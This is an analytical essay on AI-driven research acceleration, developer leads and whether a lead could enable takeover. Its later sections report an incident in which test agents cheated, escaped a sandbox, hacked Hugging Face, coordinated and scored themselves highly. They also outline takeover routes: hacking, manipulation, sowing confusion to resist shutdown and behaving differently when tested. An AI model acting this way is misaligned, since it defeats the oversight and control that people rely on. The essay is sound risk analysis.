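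Measures of output have problems too. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR argues that this implies researchers became more than twice as productive. For example, if 1% more code yields a third of a percent more research, then eight times the code yields $8^{1/3} = 2$ times the research. But Kwa assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before AI wrote most of it, and he notes that some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

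The main weakness of METR's assessment is that outsiders can't check it. METR submitted about 100 pages, but Anthropic could remove anything it considered confidential and redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on the most important points, including its view that nothing it saw in algorithms, computing power or data would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. METR itself isn't confident in this view, because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation.

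The faster pace also has other possible explanations. Epoch AI points out that reasoning models arrived alongside heavier use of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, and more computing power for answering each question. Any of these could have raised scores without AI doing more of the research. After the release of Claude Mythos Preview, Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that a one-off increase in model size was a more plausible explanation than a feedback loop. METR had better data on training compute than he did, so its finding weakens his explanation, at least for the more recent acceleration.

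Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, a post by an OpenAI employee, reports another objection from sceptics, that Anthropic's spending on computing power is growing even faster than its models' capabilities. According to Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas similarly find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, though their analysis leaves open how much of the gain came from AI.

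This contradicts METR less directly than it appears to. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training, but companies also use large amounts of it to run experiments and AI agents. If Anthropic bought far more agent time, the acceleration could come from both AI and higher spending.

METR also acknowledges that progress may have been unusually slow in its baseline period, 2023–2025, which would make an ordinary pace look like an acceleration, and that the index covers tasks that are easy to check. Ramez Naam, a futurist and one of the main critics of the case for an explosion, adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals.

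### What happens on real research tasks

Naam's own case depends on data from inside OpenAI and Google. In September 2026 OpenAI published figures on how often its agents completed research tasks without help. They succeeded 86% of the time on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. The longest tasks on which they reached 80% would take a person about 15 minutes. Extrapolating from benchmark scores, Naam would have expected them to reach 80% on tasks of about 4 hours with one of OpenAI's latest models and 11 hours with another.

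By November his figures were about 9 minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, after he adjusted OpenAI's upwards for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. The benchmark estimates were now 41 times too high for Google and 33 times too high for OpenAI. He argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's figure rose much more slowly between June and October than the benchmarks implied.

Part of the gap arises because METR bases its task times on a generally skilled programmer, while an expert who already knows the project might be up to ten times faster. Naam accepts this but points out that it can't explain the full 33-fold difference. A three- to fourfold gap would remain, plausibly because real research is harder than tests with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check.

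But the 80% threshold makes the agents' progress look unusually slow. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the agents' success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. These rates are still well below 80%, but the gains make agents useful for much longer tasks when someone can check the work and try again.

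The same figures suggest that the risk of failure doesn't simply compound as tasks get longer. A four-hour task contains fifteen stretches of 16 minutes. An agent with an independent 80% chance of getting through each would finish the whole task $0.8^{15}$, or 3.5%, of the time. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 35% of tasks at least that long. The agents may be noticing and correcting their own mistakes, or researchers may be giving them the long tasks that suit them best.

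Success also varies by task. OpenAI's agents succeeded in 79% of attempts to monitor a training run, 35% of attempts to launch one, and 25% of attempts to write the code that runs finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that agents still struggle with research judgement and planning experiments. Work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a long time to correct.

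OpenAI also asked researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of the team's staff. If the remaining 60% with agents would get as much done as the full team without them, agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. This estimate is far below the 12-fold figure from Anthropic's polls and probably more reliable, because people tend to think harder about a benefit when they have to say what they would give up for it.

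Naam's evidence is mostly about autonomy. He grants that AI makes researchers more productive and that powerful models can train smaller ones, but says AI would have to string together many research tasks over weeks or months to improve itself without people. He notes that Anthropic's chart showed Claude collaborating on or leading more than 90% of research tasks and completing none autonomously. METR instead measured the combined pace of people and AI. Both can be right, because an assistant that fails on half of its long tasks can still save a lot of time.

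Naam therefore expects very fast progress by the standards of almost any other technology, but estimates that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. If Naam uses the same threshold as Cunningham and colleagues, a loop strength of 1, his estimate implies a current strength between 0.1 and 0.2, compared with their figure of a little under 0.6. Both estimates are below the threshold, but the gap between them shows that the public data leave the loop's strength very uncertain. Naam says he could be wrong and that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

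### Why a doubled pace is not yet an explosion

A company whose progress has doubled in speed might seem to be in the early stages of an explosion. But a feedback loop can raise the speed of progress permanently without making it accelerate for ever. If staff, computers and other outside inputs keep growing at a steady rate, and loop strength stays at some value $s$ below 1, software eventually improves at

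$$\frac{\text{its speed without feedback}}{1-s}$$

A loop strength of 0.5 therefore doubles the speed, 0.75 quadruples it and 0.9 multiplies it by ten. In each case progress settles at the higher speed. If the company then stopped adding people and computers, progress would gradually slow down, because the loop can't sustain itself.

The formula also shows why a doubling of speed shouldn't be too reassuring. Raising loop strength from 0 to 0.5 doubles the speed, and so does raising it from 0.5 to 0.75. As loop strength approaches 1, small improvements in AI's usefulness to researchers have larger and larger effects.

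Anthropic's software progress may already have sped up more than its index has. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that training compute grows four- to fivefold a year across the industry, while software efficiency grows threefold. On those figures, software accounted for a little over 40% of the earlier rise in capability. If capability now rises 1.9 times as fast and growth in training compute hasn't sped up, software must be improving about three times as fast as before. If AI caused all of that speedup, the formula gives a loop strength of about two thirds.

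This is only a rough guide, because the formula describes progress after it has settled, and Anthropic's progress hasn't had time to settle. The true loop strength could be higher, with more acceleration to come, or lower, if most of the gain was a one-off. When a company first gives its researchers good agents, output jumps and progress speeds up, but if the agents then stop improving, progress slows to its old rate as ideas get harder to find.

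Greater use of AI also matters less than better AI. Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining only if it can continue without growth in outside inputs such as staff and computing power, yet companies have been buying much more agent time. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher's daily use of agents cost $2,400 in October, up 62% from September. In July, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. That growth can't continue for long because the share can't exceed 100%.

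Shortly before METR's assessment came out, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. Naam describes that threshold as a doubling of the pace. It is a sensible point to tighten precautions, but a company could pass it with a loop strength of only 0.5.

The clearest sign of a self-sustaining loop would be progress that kept accelerating while the company's staff, computers and data stayed the same. No company is likely to run that experiment, so researchers will have to estimate loop strength from its parts and check whether it is approaching 1. They would need to know how fast software efficiency is improving inside the company, how much the company spends on people, experiments and AI agents, and how much more research gets done with each new model on a fixed computing budget. A randomised trial that gave some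 teams the new model and others the previous one would be better evidence than asking people how productive they feel.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest an easier way to look for bottlenecks. Companies could ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both. If doubling the researchers alone would achieve little, adding many AI researchers wouldn't achieve much either until the company had more computing power.

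Outsiders would also need to see results beyond coding and mathematics, in the wider abilities that power depends on.

Much of this information already exists inside the companies. METR saw Anthropic's records of software efficiency, computing power and spending on agents, but the public can't use them to work out loop strength. McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He says revealing what drives the speed-up would help other developers go faster and so increase the risks METR is worried about. He has promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis of its pace.

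## How far ahead of its rivals can one developer get?

A developer that doubles its pace of progress doesn't extend its lead over a rival that also doubles its pace. But if the rival stays at the old pace and can't copy anything, the lead grows every year by a year's worth of the rival's progress.

In practice, followers copy the leader by reading published research, buying its products and hiring its staff, and some of them steal. They also rediscover methods, which is easier once somebody has shown that a method works. The size of a lead therefore depends on how fast followers copy and rediscover compared with how fast the leader's research advances.

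### Do AI projects need each other?

In the 2008 debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky, Hanson listed conditions that affect how big a lead the winner of a technological contest gets. The lead tends to be large when quality depends on a few crucial design choices, or when whoever arrives first can easily seize something valuable and defend it. It tends to be small when competitors share standards, need inputs from each other or can find out what the others are doing. He pointed out that our form of life seems to have eliminated all others on Earth, whereas farming and industry left many winners. He attributed the difference mainly to information leaking more easily in the two later cases.

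In *Two draft papers*, a 2006 mailing-list message, Hanson had already argued that an AI could progress rapidly in isolation only if it had a far more effective way of producing knowledge and found sharing knowledge internally vastly easier than sharing it with outsiders. A modest advantage wouldn't be enough. People already share ideas within their own heads much more easily than with each other, yet most innovation comes from ideas that pass between people, because one person alone discovers so little.

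The comparison with one person is weaker for a company that runs a million copies of a capable AI. Together, the copies could discover a great deal, and they could probably share it more easily than people can because they all start with the same learned concepts.

Yudkowsky thought the gains would stay with one AI because projects couldn't easily exchange what their systems had learned. Even two AIs running the same source code would each form their own concept of an apple when they first saw one, so they would in effect think in different languages. The exchange would be much harder between AIs with different designs. He expected similar barriers to selling an improvement in one AI's source code to another AI.

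He also thought a capable AI would have little need of specialists, because the abilities that let it do biology research would also suit it to many other jobs. He compared a world of AIs with one human-level skill each to an economy that could make toasters but not light bulbs, and found both implausible.

Hanson answered that new technologies usually start out in many incompatible styles and then converge. Once they do, he argued, groups that share improvements tend to beat loners who start from scratch. AI has largely converged since then. The leading developers build on the transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017, and train on much of the same text.

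But Hanson also called it "pure fantasy" that raw data and the right architecture could produce human-level intelligence, and language models have advanced a great deal by roughly that method. He was more accurate in saying that an AI would have to inherit a large part of what humanity already knows. Language models do this by learning from human writing, and the leader's rivals can use most of the same writing.

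Even if projects can trade, the leader may not want to. Yudkowsky thought some technologies advance so smoothly that nobody pulls away even when everyone keeps secrets. With steeper technologies, such as nanotechnology in his view, a participant that keeps its secrets can pull ahead through compound growth, but sharing keeps everybody close. He expected AI to have "upward cliffs", where one more discovery gives a participant the option of taking over, even if it has shared all its earlier ones. An AI with no concern for people would then compare the gains from trade (10 in his illustration) with the gains from taking everything (1,000).

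Hanson objected that people can turn any big technology into a war by expecting others to treat it as one, and he wanted evidence that AI was different. His warning applies best to Yudkowsky's middle group, where developers who believe that the winner will take everything stop sharing and so make their belief come true. Hanson suggested that developers who feared falling behind could buy shares in each other or agree to exchange certain kinds of information.

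### Kokotajlo's argument for a long lead

Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that a project could overpower the world without innovating faster than everyone else combined, which people who expect a soft takeoff often say it would have to do. In his simple model, each project can use every published idea plus any it has kept secret. For example, suppose the rest of the world publishes 900 ideas, the leader finds 50 and keeps them secret, and its nearest rival does the same with 40. The leader can then use 950 ideas and the rival 940, so the leader is ahead even though it found only about 5% of the total.

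Kokotajlo then asked how long a lead would have to be. He thought that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest nation could have conquered the world as it had been 30 years earlier. For example, the best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860. If progress became 10 times as fast, a three-year lead would give the same advantage as those 30 years, and if it became 100 times as fast, a lead of about four months would.

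He thought a project could stay that far ahead because leaks and spying depend on people and institutions, which wouldn't speed up as much as research. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still didn't build a bomb until four years after the United States. England failed to keep its early industrial techniques secret, but it had to guard a whole economy for decades, while an AI company would only have to guard itself for a few years. He also thought investors or a parent company would support a project even if it sold little. DeepMind was then costing its parent company about a billion dollars a year.

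Rivals could form a coalition and share their research. Kokotajlo expected this to be harder than agreeing on a trade embargo, because he thought AI progress depended on a few unusual people talking face to face. He concluded that a soft takeoff had at least a 30% chance of giving one project, or one AI, a decisive strategic advantage.

### The mistake he found

A few months later, Kokotajlo noticed that he had confused a lead measured in hoarded ideas with a lead measured in clock time. He explains the error in his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. As far as he could tell, none of his critics had caught it.

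Suppose researchers find 100 ideas a year, and the leader is three years ahead because it has 300 ideas that nobody else knows. If researchers start finding 1,000 ideas a year, those 300 ideas put it less than four months ahead, and it would need 3,000 to stay three years ahead. Kokotajlo therefore thinks keeping a three-year lead throughout a soft takeoff would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to thirty years in the twentieth century, unless the leader produces much of the progress itself.

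He compares the projects to two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second car stays three seconds behind. The same holds for the projects if each speeds up only through its own discoveries. Public research is like a strong wind that blows on both cars equally. If most of the acceleration comes from this wind, the distance grows only slightly, and the second car needs much less time to cover it.

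The same distinction matters for a lead of four months if progress becomes ten times as fast.

| What speeds up tenfold | The leader's advantage, in months of progress at the old pace | Time the follower needs to catch up with the leader's present position |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 4 months |
| Both developers, on the same day | 4 | 12 days |
| Each developer, when it reaches the same capability | 40 | 4 months |
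| Only the leader (one year later) | 112 | 112 months |

If each developer has to reach the necessary capability by itself, the leader spends four months alone at ten times the old pace and makes 40 months of old-pace progress. If imitation speeds up tenfold at the same moment as the leader's research, the advantage is still four months of old-pace progress.

A leader's final lead also depends on how much of the research it does in secret. Take the leader with 300 secret ideas, and suppose the world finds 1,000 ideas a year for three years. The leader hides everything it finds, everyone else publishes, and nothing leaks. If the leader finds 10% of the new ideas, it will end up eight months ahead, and if it finds 30%, 21 months ahead. It would have to find 45% to finish with the three-year lead it started with.

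Kokotajlo suggests that a company with 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably get a decisive advantage. In this example, the company's lead is shorter than the three years his argument requires at a tenfold pace, though its share of the research might grow as it pulled ahead.

He still thinks that faster progress shortens the lead an actor needs, and that a lead of up to three years is plausible in AI. He also tentatively expects a decisive advantage to be more likely than in past technological revolutions, because spying won't speed up as much as AI research. But he accepts that the corrected argument supports nearly the opposite of his original conclusion, namely that the more widely progress is distributed, the harder it is for anyone to get far ahead.

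Countries may have a better chance than companies of getting far ahead. The review quotes Christiano's view that "it wouldn't be crazy" for a major power to pull ahead technologically and eventually win a war easily. Christiano expects this to take less and less time if progress accelerates, but he doesn't think a company could plausibly do the same.

An AI model on sale can speed up research at every developer that can afford it, whereas a better model that a company uses only internally speeds up that company's research alone. METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had doubled, but this doesn't show whether Anthropic's lead has grown, because its rivals may have sped up too.

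### How close are the followers?

GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year after its release in March 2023. Epoch AI reported in July 2026 that the second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted barely three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead had changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and the median model held it for about seven weeks.

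Those figures count models, so a company that replaces its own best model adds to the total. Globaia, a website that charts Epoch AI's data, counts 12 times when the record passed from one company to another. Frequent changes suggest that several developers are close together, but they don't show that anyone is copying, because developers of equal ability will take turns in first place if they release their models in different months.

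Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are a better guide to how quickly capability spreads. Epoch AI finds that the best of them have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. The average capability gap was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The lag between countries has been longer. Epoch AI finds that since 2023, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months. Every model at the frontier in that period came from the United States.

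A lead of a few months can mean a large difference in capability. Epoch AI reports that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without extended reasoning. The open-weight models of 2026 were only four months behind, but the gap was 8 points, more than a year's progress at the slower rate.

These averages don't quite agree, because at 14 points a year, a gap of 8 points should take about seven months to close, not four. The best models may have improved unusually fast in 2026, or a few large jumps may have distorted the averages. In either case, "four months behind" is an estimate of how long followers took to reach a given score, not of how much weaker their models are.

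### Models that outsiders can't see

Public rankings miss any model a company keeps to itself. If the leader uses its models for six months before releasing them, a rival four months behind the public frontier is ten months behind, unless it is also holding back models. Zvi's *AI #190*, a newsletter issue from October 2026, notes that OpenAI had just published solutions to hundreds of mathematical problems. The solutions came from a model OpenAI hadn't released.

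A hidden model can widen its owner's lead if it is good at AI research, because rivals don't get the same help. But a company that hides everything has nothing to sell, and Kokotajlo's review lists lost sales among the things that could shrink a lead, since rivals that reinvest their profits may pull ahead. Zvi puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion. Finding investors to replace that much money every quarter would be far harder than covering DeepMind's losses was in 2019.

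A company can sell access to a model while keeping the weights and training methods secret, so it earns revenue without publishing its discoveries. The review also notes that a company known to be in the lead can attract staff and investors more easily, may collect more data from its users, and can lobby for regulations that make it harder for competitors to enter the market.

### Computing power and compound growth

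Some people think computing power matters more than having the best model at any moment. *The Real AI Race Isn't About Models. It's About Compute*, a CFR podcast episode on the rivalry between the United States and China, takes its title from this view.

Rivals can match a developer's ideas more easily than its chips, because they can all read a published method at once but have to buy, house and power any extra chips. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, though it has changed the rules several times. These controls can widen the gap between countries, but they don't put one American company ahead of another.

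Extra resources also bring diminishing returns. If quadrupling research effort only doubles the rate of discovery, as with the $\lambda$ of 0.5 used earlier, a developer with four times its rival's resources moves twelve months further ahead in a year. That is a large gain, but it assumes the rival copies nothing.

Over a longer period, compound growth could turn a small lead into a large one. In 2025 Forethought asked whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world. A country that did so might come to dominate without attacking anyone.

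Under ordinary exponential growth, a head start alone doesn't let a developer increase its relative lead. If two economies both double every four years and one is a year ahead, the leader will always be about 1.19 times as large as the other. The ratio increases only if each doubling comes sooner than the last. Suppose countries A and B both start with an output of 1 and follow the same path, with B a year behind. The first doubling takes four years, the second two, the third one, and each later doubling half as long as the one before.

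| Years since A started | A's output | B's output | A's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 1.7 | 54% |
| 6 | 4 | 2.8 | 59% |
| 7 | 8 | 4 | 67% |
| 7.5 | 16 | 5.7 | 74% |
| 7.75 | 32 | 6.7 | 83% |
| 7.875 | 64 | 7.3 | 90% |

A's share rises from 54% to 90% in less than four years, although B never slows down and is never more than a year behind.

The example assumes that growth keeps accelerating and that A's technology doesn't reach B early. Trade makes the second assumption less likely to hold, since A would probably want B's raw materials and B could ask for machines in return. Growth must also reach physical limits eventually. B would then reach the same size a year after A, unless A had used that year to claim land, energy or minerals that B needed. Hanson's condition about seizing and defending resources therefore matters, because a temporary lead may become permanent if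 A can take resources easily and hold on to them.

### How followers catch up

When a company sells access to its model, rivals can collect the model's answers. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on the outputs of a better one, which can be much cheaper than working out independently how to produce equally good outputs. Zvi was still covering disputes over large-scale distillation in October 2026. Distillation can keep a follower close to the best public models, but a follower can't distill a model that the leader uses only internally.

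People who change jobs can take some of that hidden knowledge with them. An engineer who knows which of ten expensive experiments worked can save a new employer the other nine. Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI, so they didn't have to start from nothing. But an engineer's knowledge goes out of date sooner when research speeds up.

Stealing a model's weights could close the gap much faster. A thief who copies the weights has the finished model and needs only computers to run it, whereas Soviet engineers still had to produce the material for an atomic bomb and build it after spies passed on the design. Insiders are one risk. Zvi reports that OpenAI caught one of its employees planting a physical bug.

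Christiano worries most about theft from a company that is trying to be careful. In an interview from November 2026, which Zvi summarises, he says that if developers built very powerful AI and delayed deploying it for safety reasons, there would be "a good chance" that the systems or the techniques behind them would leak or be stolen. The company would then be in a close race just when it wanted to slow down. According to the summary, it also seems impossible to protect a model from a hostile state once the big cloud providers are running it on a substantial fraction of the world's AI chips, though there is at least some chance of protecting a model that stays inside the company.

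In Christiano and Wiblin (2026), *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano argues that developers should probably slow down now, until their security and risk management are good enough to let them stop later. On this view, better security could make a pause possible. But it would also help a leader that didn't pause get further ahead of its rivals.

Theft limits a lead without removing it. Suppose a thief gets a new copy every six months and needs a month to put it to use. The thief is then between one and seven months behind. If the leader's research becomes ten times as fast and the thief is no quicker, the delay stays the same but is now equivalent to between 10 and 70 months of progress at the old pace. Kokotajlo's point about spying still holds in this case despite his correction, because the thief doesn't automatically speed up with the leader. But if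 the stolen model is itself a good AI researcher, a rival with enough chips could use it to improve AI at the leader's speed, without waiting for the next theft.

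## Would a large lead be enough to take control?

A company or state with the best AI would still face everyone else's armies, nuclear weapons and police. Its lead would give it a decisive strategic advantage only if it could overcome these before rivals caught up or found another way to stop it.

### What the leader would need

*The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2026) sorts experts by what they expect from advanced AI. One camp expects the first developer of superintelligence to disarm its opponents quickly and with little loss. This camp thinks the developer could use new weapons of mass destruction, defences that could stop a nuclear attack, cyberattacks that prevent retaliation, vast drone swarms and automated factories. Another camp expects AI to take over much human work without ever producing military technology that lets one actor prevail over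 all the others.

A rival with nuclear weapons is the hardest to disarm, because a few surviving warheads could destroy the leader's cities. Suppose the rival has 200 warheads and an attack disables each one with 99% reliability. If the failures are independent, the chance that no warhead survives is $0.99^{200}$, or 13%. At 99.9% reliability, that chance rises to 82%, which leaves an 18% chance that at least one survives. A method that disabled the rival's whole command system would avoid this problem, but the leader couldn't test it on the real target without revealing it.

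New weapons need factories and electricity, however good the designs are. The most advanced AI chips come mainly from Taiwan, where the manufacturer relies on Dutch machines, so a leader that started a war might cut off its own chip supply. An AI acting against everyone's wishes would also need robots or cooperative people to keep the power stations running. Cyberattacks and persuasion need much less new hardware, so a leader could probably use them sooner.

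The leader then has to act in time. Say it needs $C$ months to build enough to win. Its rival gets the same technology $L$ months later and needs another $D$ months to build enough to deter an attack. The leader has an opening only if

$$C < L + D$$

If the lead is six months and $D$ is three months, a leader that needs two years never gets a chance to act, while one that needs four months has five months in which to do so. $D$ is often much shorter than $C$, because a deterrent only has to make an attack too damaging for the attacker, not win a war. Nuclear powers already have a deterrent, so the leader would have to neutralise that as well.

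### The American nuclear monopoly

Bostrom's account of why the United States didn't use its nuclear monopoly to conquer the world concentrates on motives, but the country also lacked the means. Official American figures, which the government later declassified, give the size of the stockpile:

| Year | Atomic bombs |
|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 |
| 1946 | 9 |
| 1947 | 13 |
| 1948 | 50 |
| 1949 | 170 |

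Fifty bombs of about 20 kilotons each would release as much energy as a million tons of TNT. Britain and the United States dropped about 2.7 million tons of bombs in Europe during the Second World War, and Germany surrendered only after Allied armies had overrun it. (The comparison is rough, since much of a conventional bomb's weight is casing, and a nuclear bomb wastes a lot of its energy on the centre of its target.)

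Delivery was another limit. Early bombs took a trained team about two days to assemble, and in 1948 the air force had only around thirty bombers that could carry them. The bombers needed bases in Britain or elsewhere within reach of the Soviet Union.

In May 1949 a committee of American officers under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon assessed a plan to drop 133 atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities. The committee estimated that the attack would kill up to 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40%. But it didn't expect this to make the Soviet Union surrender, or to stop the Soviet army from advancing into western Europe.

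American planners also knew too little about the Soviet Union. They had poor maps of its interior and relied partly on photographs that German aircraft had taken during the war. The CIA thought the Soviets would most likely have their first bomb in mid-1953, but they tested one in August 1949. An AI developer could similarly overestimate its lead, particularly if a rival had secretly stolen its model.

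Finally, few Americans wanted another war. The armed forces shrank from about 12 million people in 1945 to about 1.5 million in 1947, far too few to occupy the Soviet Union, let alone the world.

By 1949, the United States had held a monopoly on the atomic bomb for four years and still hadn't built what it needed to win a war. This is good evidence that a monopoly on one weapon doesn't amount to control. It is weaker evidence about AI, because AI might also find the targets, design the aircraft and do the work of the missing soldiers. An AI leader would overcome these limits only if it could do most of these things at once, before rivals caught up.

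### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

Some forces have taken control of whole regions from much larger opponents. Kokotajlo's 2020 essay *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* describes three cases from the early sixteenth century. The numbers below are historians' usual estimates, and those for the defenders are very uncertain.

| Commander | His force | What he faced |
|---|---|---|
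| Hernán Cortés, Mexico, 1519 | About 500 soldiers and 16 horses | The Aztec Empire, with several million people |
| Francisco Pizarro, Peru, 1532 | 168 men | An Inca army of perhaps 80,000 |
| Afonso de Albuquerque, Indian Ocean, 1507–1515 | About 500 men at Hormuz and 1,200 at Malacca | Rich trading ports with far more defenders |

Cortés held the Aztec capital within about two years. Pizarro captured the Inca emperor at their first meeting. By the time Afonso died in 1515, Portugal controlled Hormuz, Goa and Malacca, three of the most important ports in the Indian Ocean.

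All three had better ships and weapons than their opponents, but this advantage was far too small for them to win by force alone. Kokotajlo thinks they won by combining it with more experience and cunning in war and diplomacy. He concludes that an AI might be able to take over without being far ahead of the rest of the world in technology or owning much of its wealth.

One objection is that disease explains much of the Spanish success in Mexico and Peru. Smallpox reached the Aztec capital in 1520 and killed the emperor Cuitláhuac. In Peru, an epidemic had probably killed the previous Inca emperor some years before Pizarro arrived, and the emperor's sons had then fought a civil war. But disease doesn't explain Afonso's victories, because people around the Indian Ocean had long lived with the same diseases as Europeans.

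Local allies matter more. Cortés besieged the Aztec capital in 1521 with roughly 900 Spaniards and tens of thousands of Tlaxcalans and other enemies of the Aztecs, yet the Spaniards ended up ruling Mexico, including the Tlaxcalans. A newcomer that can't defeat everyone may still win by turning existing enemies against each other, and an AI could try this too.

The cases also come from a biased sample, since people remember the expeditions that succeeded. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez marched into Florida with about 300 men, of whom four survived. Afonso failed to take Aden in 1513, and even his successes gave him only ports and sea routes, not the lands behind them. The three victories show that a small force can sometimes take over a region whose people are divided and don't recognise the threat, but not how often this happens. The defenders also had no nuclear weapons and couldn't warn each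 other by telephone.

### Why fight when you can trade?

A takeover by many AIs requires them to act together, and the AI researcher Matthew Barnett doubts they will. In an outline he posted for criticism, he argues that a unified set of AIs is unlikely to take over the world violently, at least while people are in charge. He accepts that some AIs may have aims very different from ours and may hide them, but he expects such AIs to compete, trade and live under laws, much as people do.

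His first argument is that other AIs would be about as powerful. Wealth, company revenue and national power are very unequally distributed, but one person, firm or country rarely has more than 80% of the total. Copies of the same AI might not unite, because further training will make them different and each might care mainly about itself. He expects AIs to get better at coordinating gradually, which would give people time to notice and respond.

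Critics point out that Barnett's list of comparisons leaves out biological species, one of which dominates the others. They also doubt that people would act on what they noticed, given how slowly governments have responded to climate change.

Barnett's second argument is that even an AI that could win a war would usually do better by making a deal. War destroys things that both sides want, and the stronger side might lose. Suppose an AI has a 90% chance of winning everything, but the war would destroy a fifth of it. On average, the AI would expect to get 72% of the present total ($0.9 \times 0.8$) and humanity 8%. Any peaceful division that gives the AI between 72% and 92% is therefore better for both.

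By the same arithmetic, peace might leave people very little. If the AI has a 99% chance of winning and the war would destroy only 1% of what is at stake, it will accept nothing below about 98%. One critic adds that an AI able to build on a vast scale in space might care little about losing fifty years to rebuilding on Earth.

Both sides also have to trust the deal. The political scientist James Fearon argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that states can fight even when a peaceful bargain would suit them both, because neither can be sure the other will keep its promises once the balance of power changes. AI could make this problem severe. If AIs came to own 95% of the world's capital within a few years but had no vote, human governments might be tempted to tax that capital away. An AI that expected its developer to replace it within months would also have a reason to act before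 then.

Barnett agrees that a sudden shift in power is a real problem, and recommends giving AIs legal rights so that they have less reason to revolt. But he doubts that AIs with unwanted aims would all be on one side. That is a good reason to doubt that a single AI will end up in control, but divisions among AIs would protect people less than it seems, just as Cortés's allies and enemies in Mexico had no common plan and both lost their independence.

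### How Christiano thinks AI could take over

Christiano has long argued for a soft takeoff, but in November 2026 he gave three public lectures in Toronto warning that AI might take over within a few years. He had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking only for himself. In the first lecture, which Christiano and Wiblin reproduce, he says that in a takeover, one AI system or a great many, with goals of their own, would "call the shots" as people do today. He says even the US president would be as powerless against them as an ordinary person is against the US military.

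He relies heavily on an incident from July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing in a supposedly sealed environment found that cheating was the quickest way to complete their tasks. According to El Diario de Sonora's *Miembro de la junta de OpenAI advierte que un accidente de IA* (2026), the agents got onto the open internet and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and code, to learn how OpenAI was evaluating them. In less than a week they controlled parts of OpenAI's own systems and were giving themselves high scores.

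Christiano thinks this was almost how an attempted takeover would go. The main differences were that the agents didn't treat people as obstacles and weren't trying to take over completely. In the takeover he imagines, a much more capable group of AIs gains control of a company, spreads across the internet, absorbs other companies and recruits human allies, with each success making the next one easier.

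The incident is also relevant to Barnett's doubts about coordination. METR's investigation found that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. So AIs can already organise themselves on a fairly large scale without anyone telling them to. But these agents all came from one developer and faced the same kind of test, and hundreds of them didn't take part.

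Christiano expects future AIs to have several advantages over people. Some are sheer numbers and speed. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports his view that within four years there could be billions of AI systems that think far faster than the best humans and outperform them at everything. The others answer the list of things a leader would need:

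- **Hacking.** AI systems have already carried out complex attacks on businesses and governments, so this is the advantage with the most evidence behind it.
- **Persuasion and politics.** An AI could manipulate people or set groups with conflicting aims against each other.
- **Robots.** An AI might take control of robots and infrastructure that other people had built, which would save it from having to build its own.
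- **Weapons.** It might invent new kinds that its opponents have no defence against.

A month before the lectures, Christiano said in BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"* that if such systems fought humans openly, "it would be very hard for humanity to prevail".

Christiano thinks even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could have abilities that left people with very little chance of competing with it or controlling it, according to Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026). Such a system might still be bad at war and politics for lack of experience, which Kokotajlo credits with part of the conquistadors' success. Christiano's claim is harder to test than the claim about hacking, since nobody has seen an AI run a factory or an army against serious opposition.

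People could still try to switch the AI off, but they would have to agree to do it. In *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026), Christiano says that if a government tried to regain control, the AI could "create confusion about what is happening", so that ordinary people couldn't tell whether the danger came from the AI, from a government abusing it or from a technology company. Some of them might then defend the AI in good faith.

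A country that shut down its AI would also lose the AI's help while other countries went on using theirs. And people might not realise in time that they needed to act, because AI systems can recognise when someone is testing them and adjust their behaviour.

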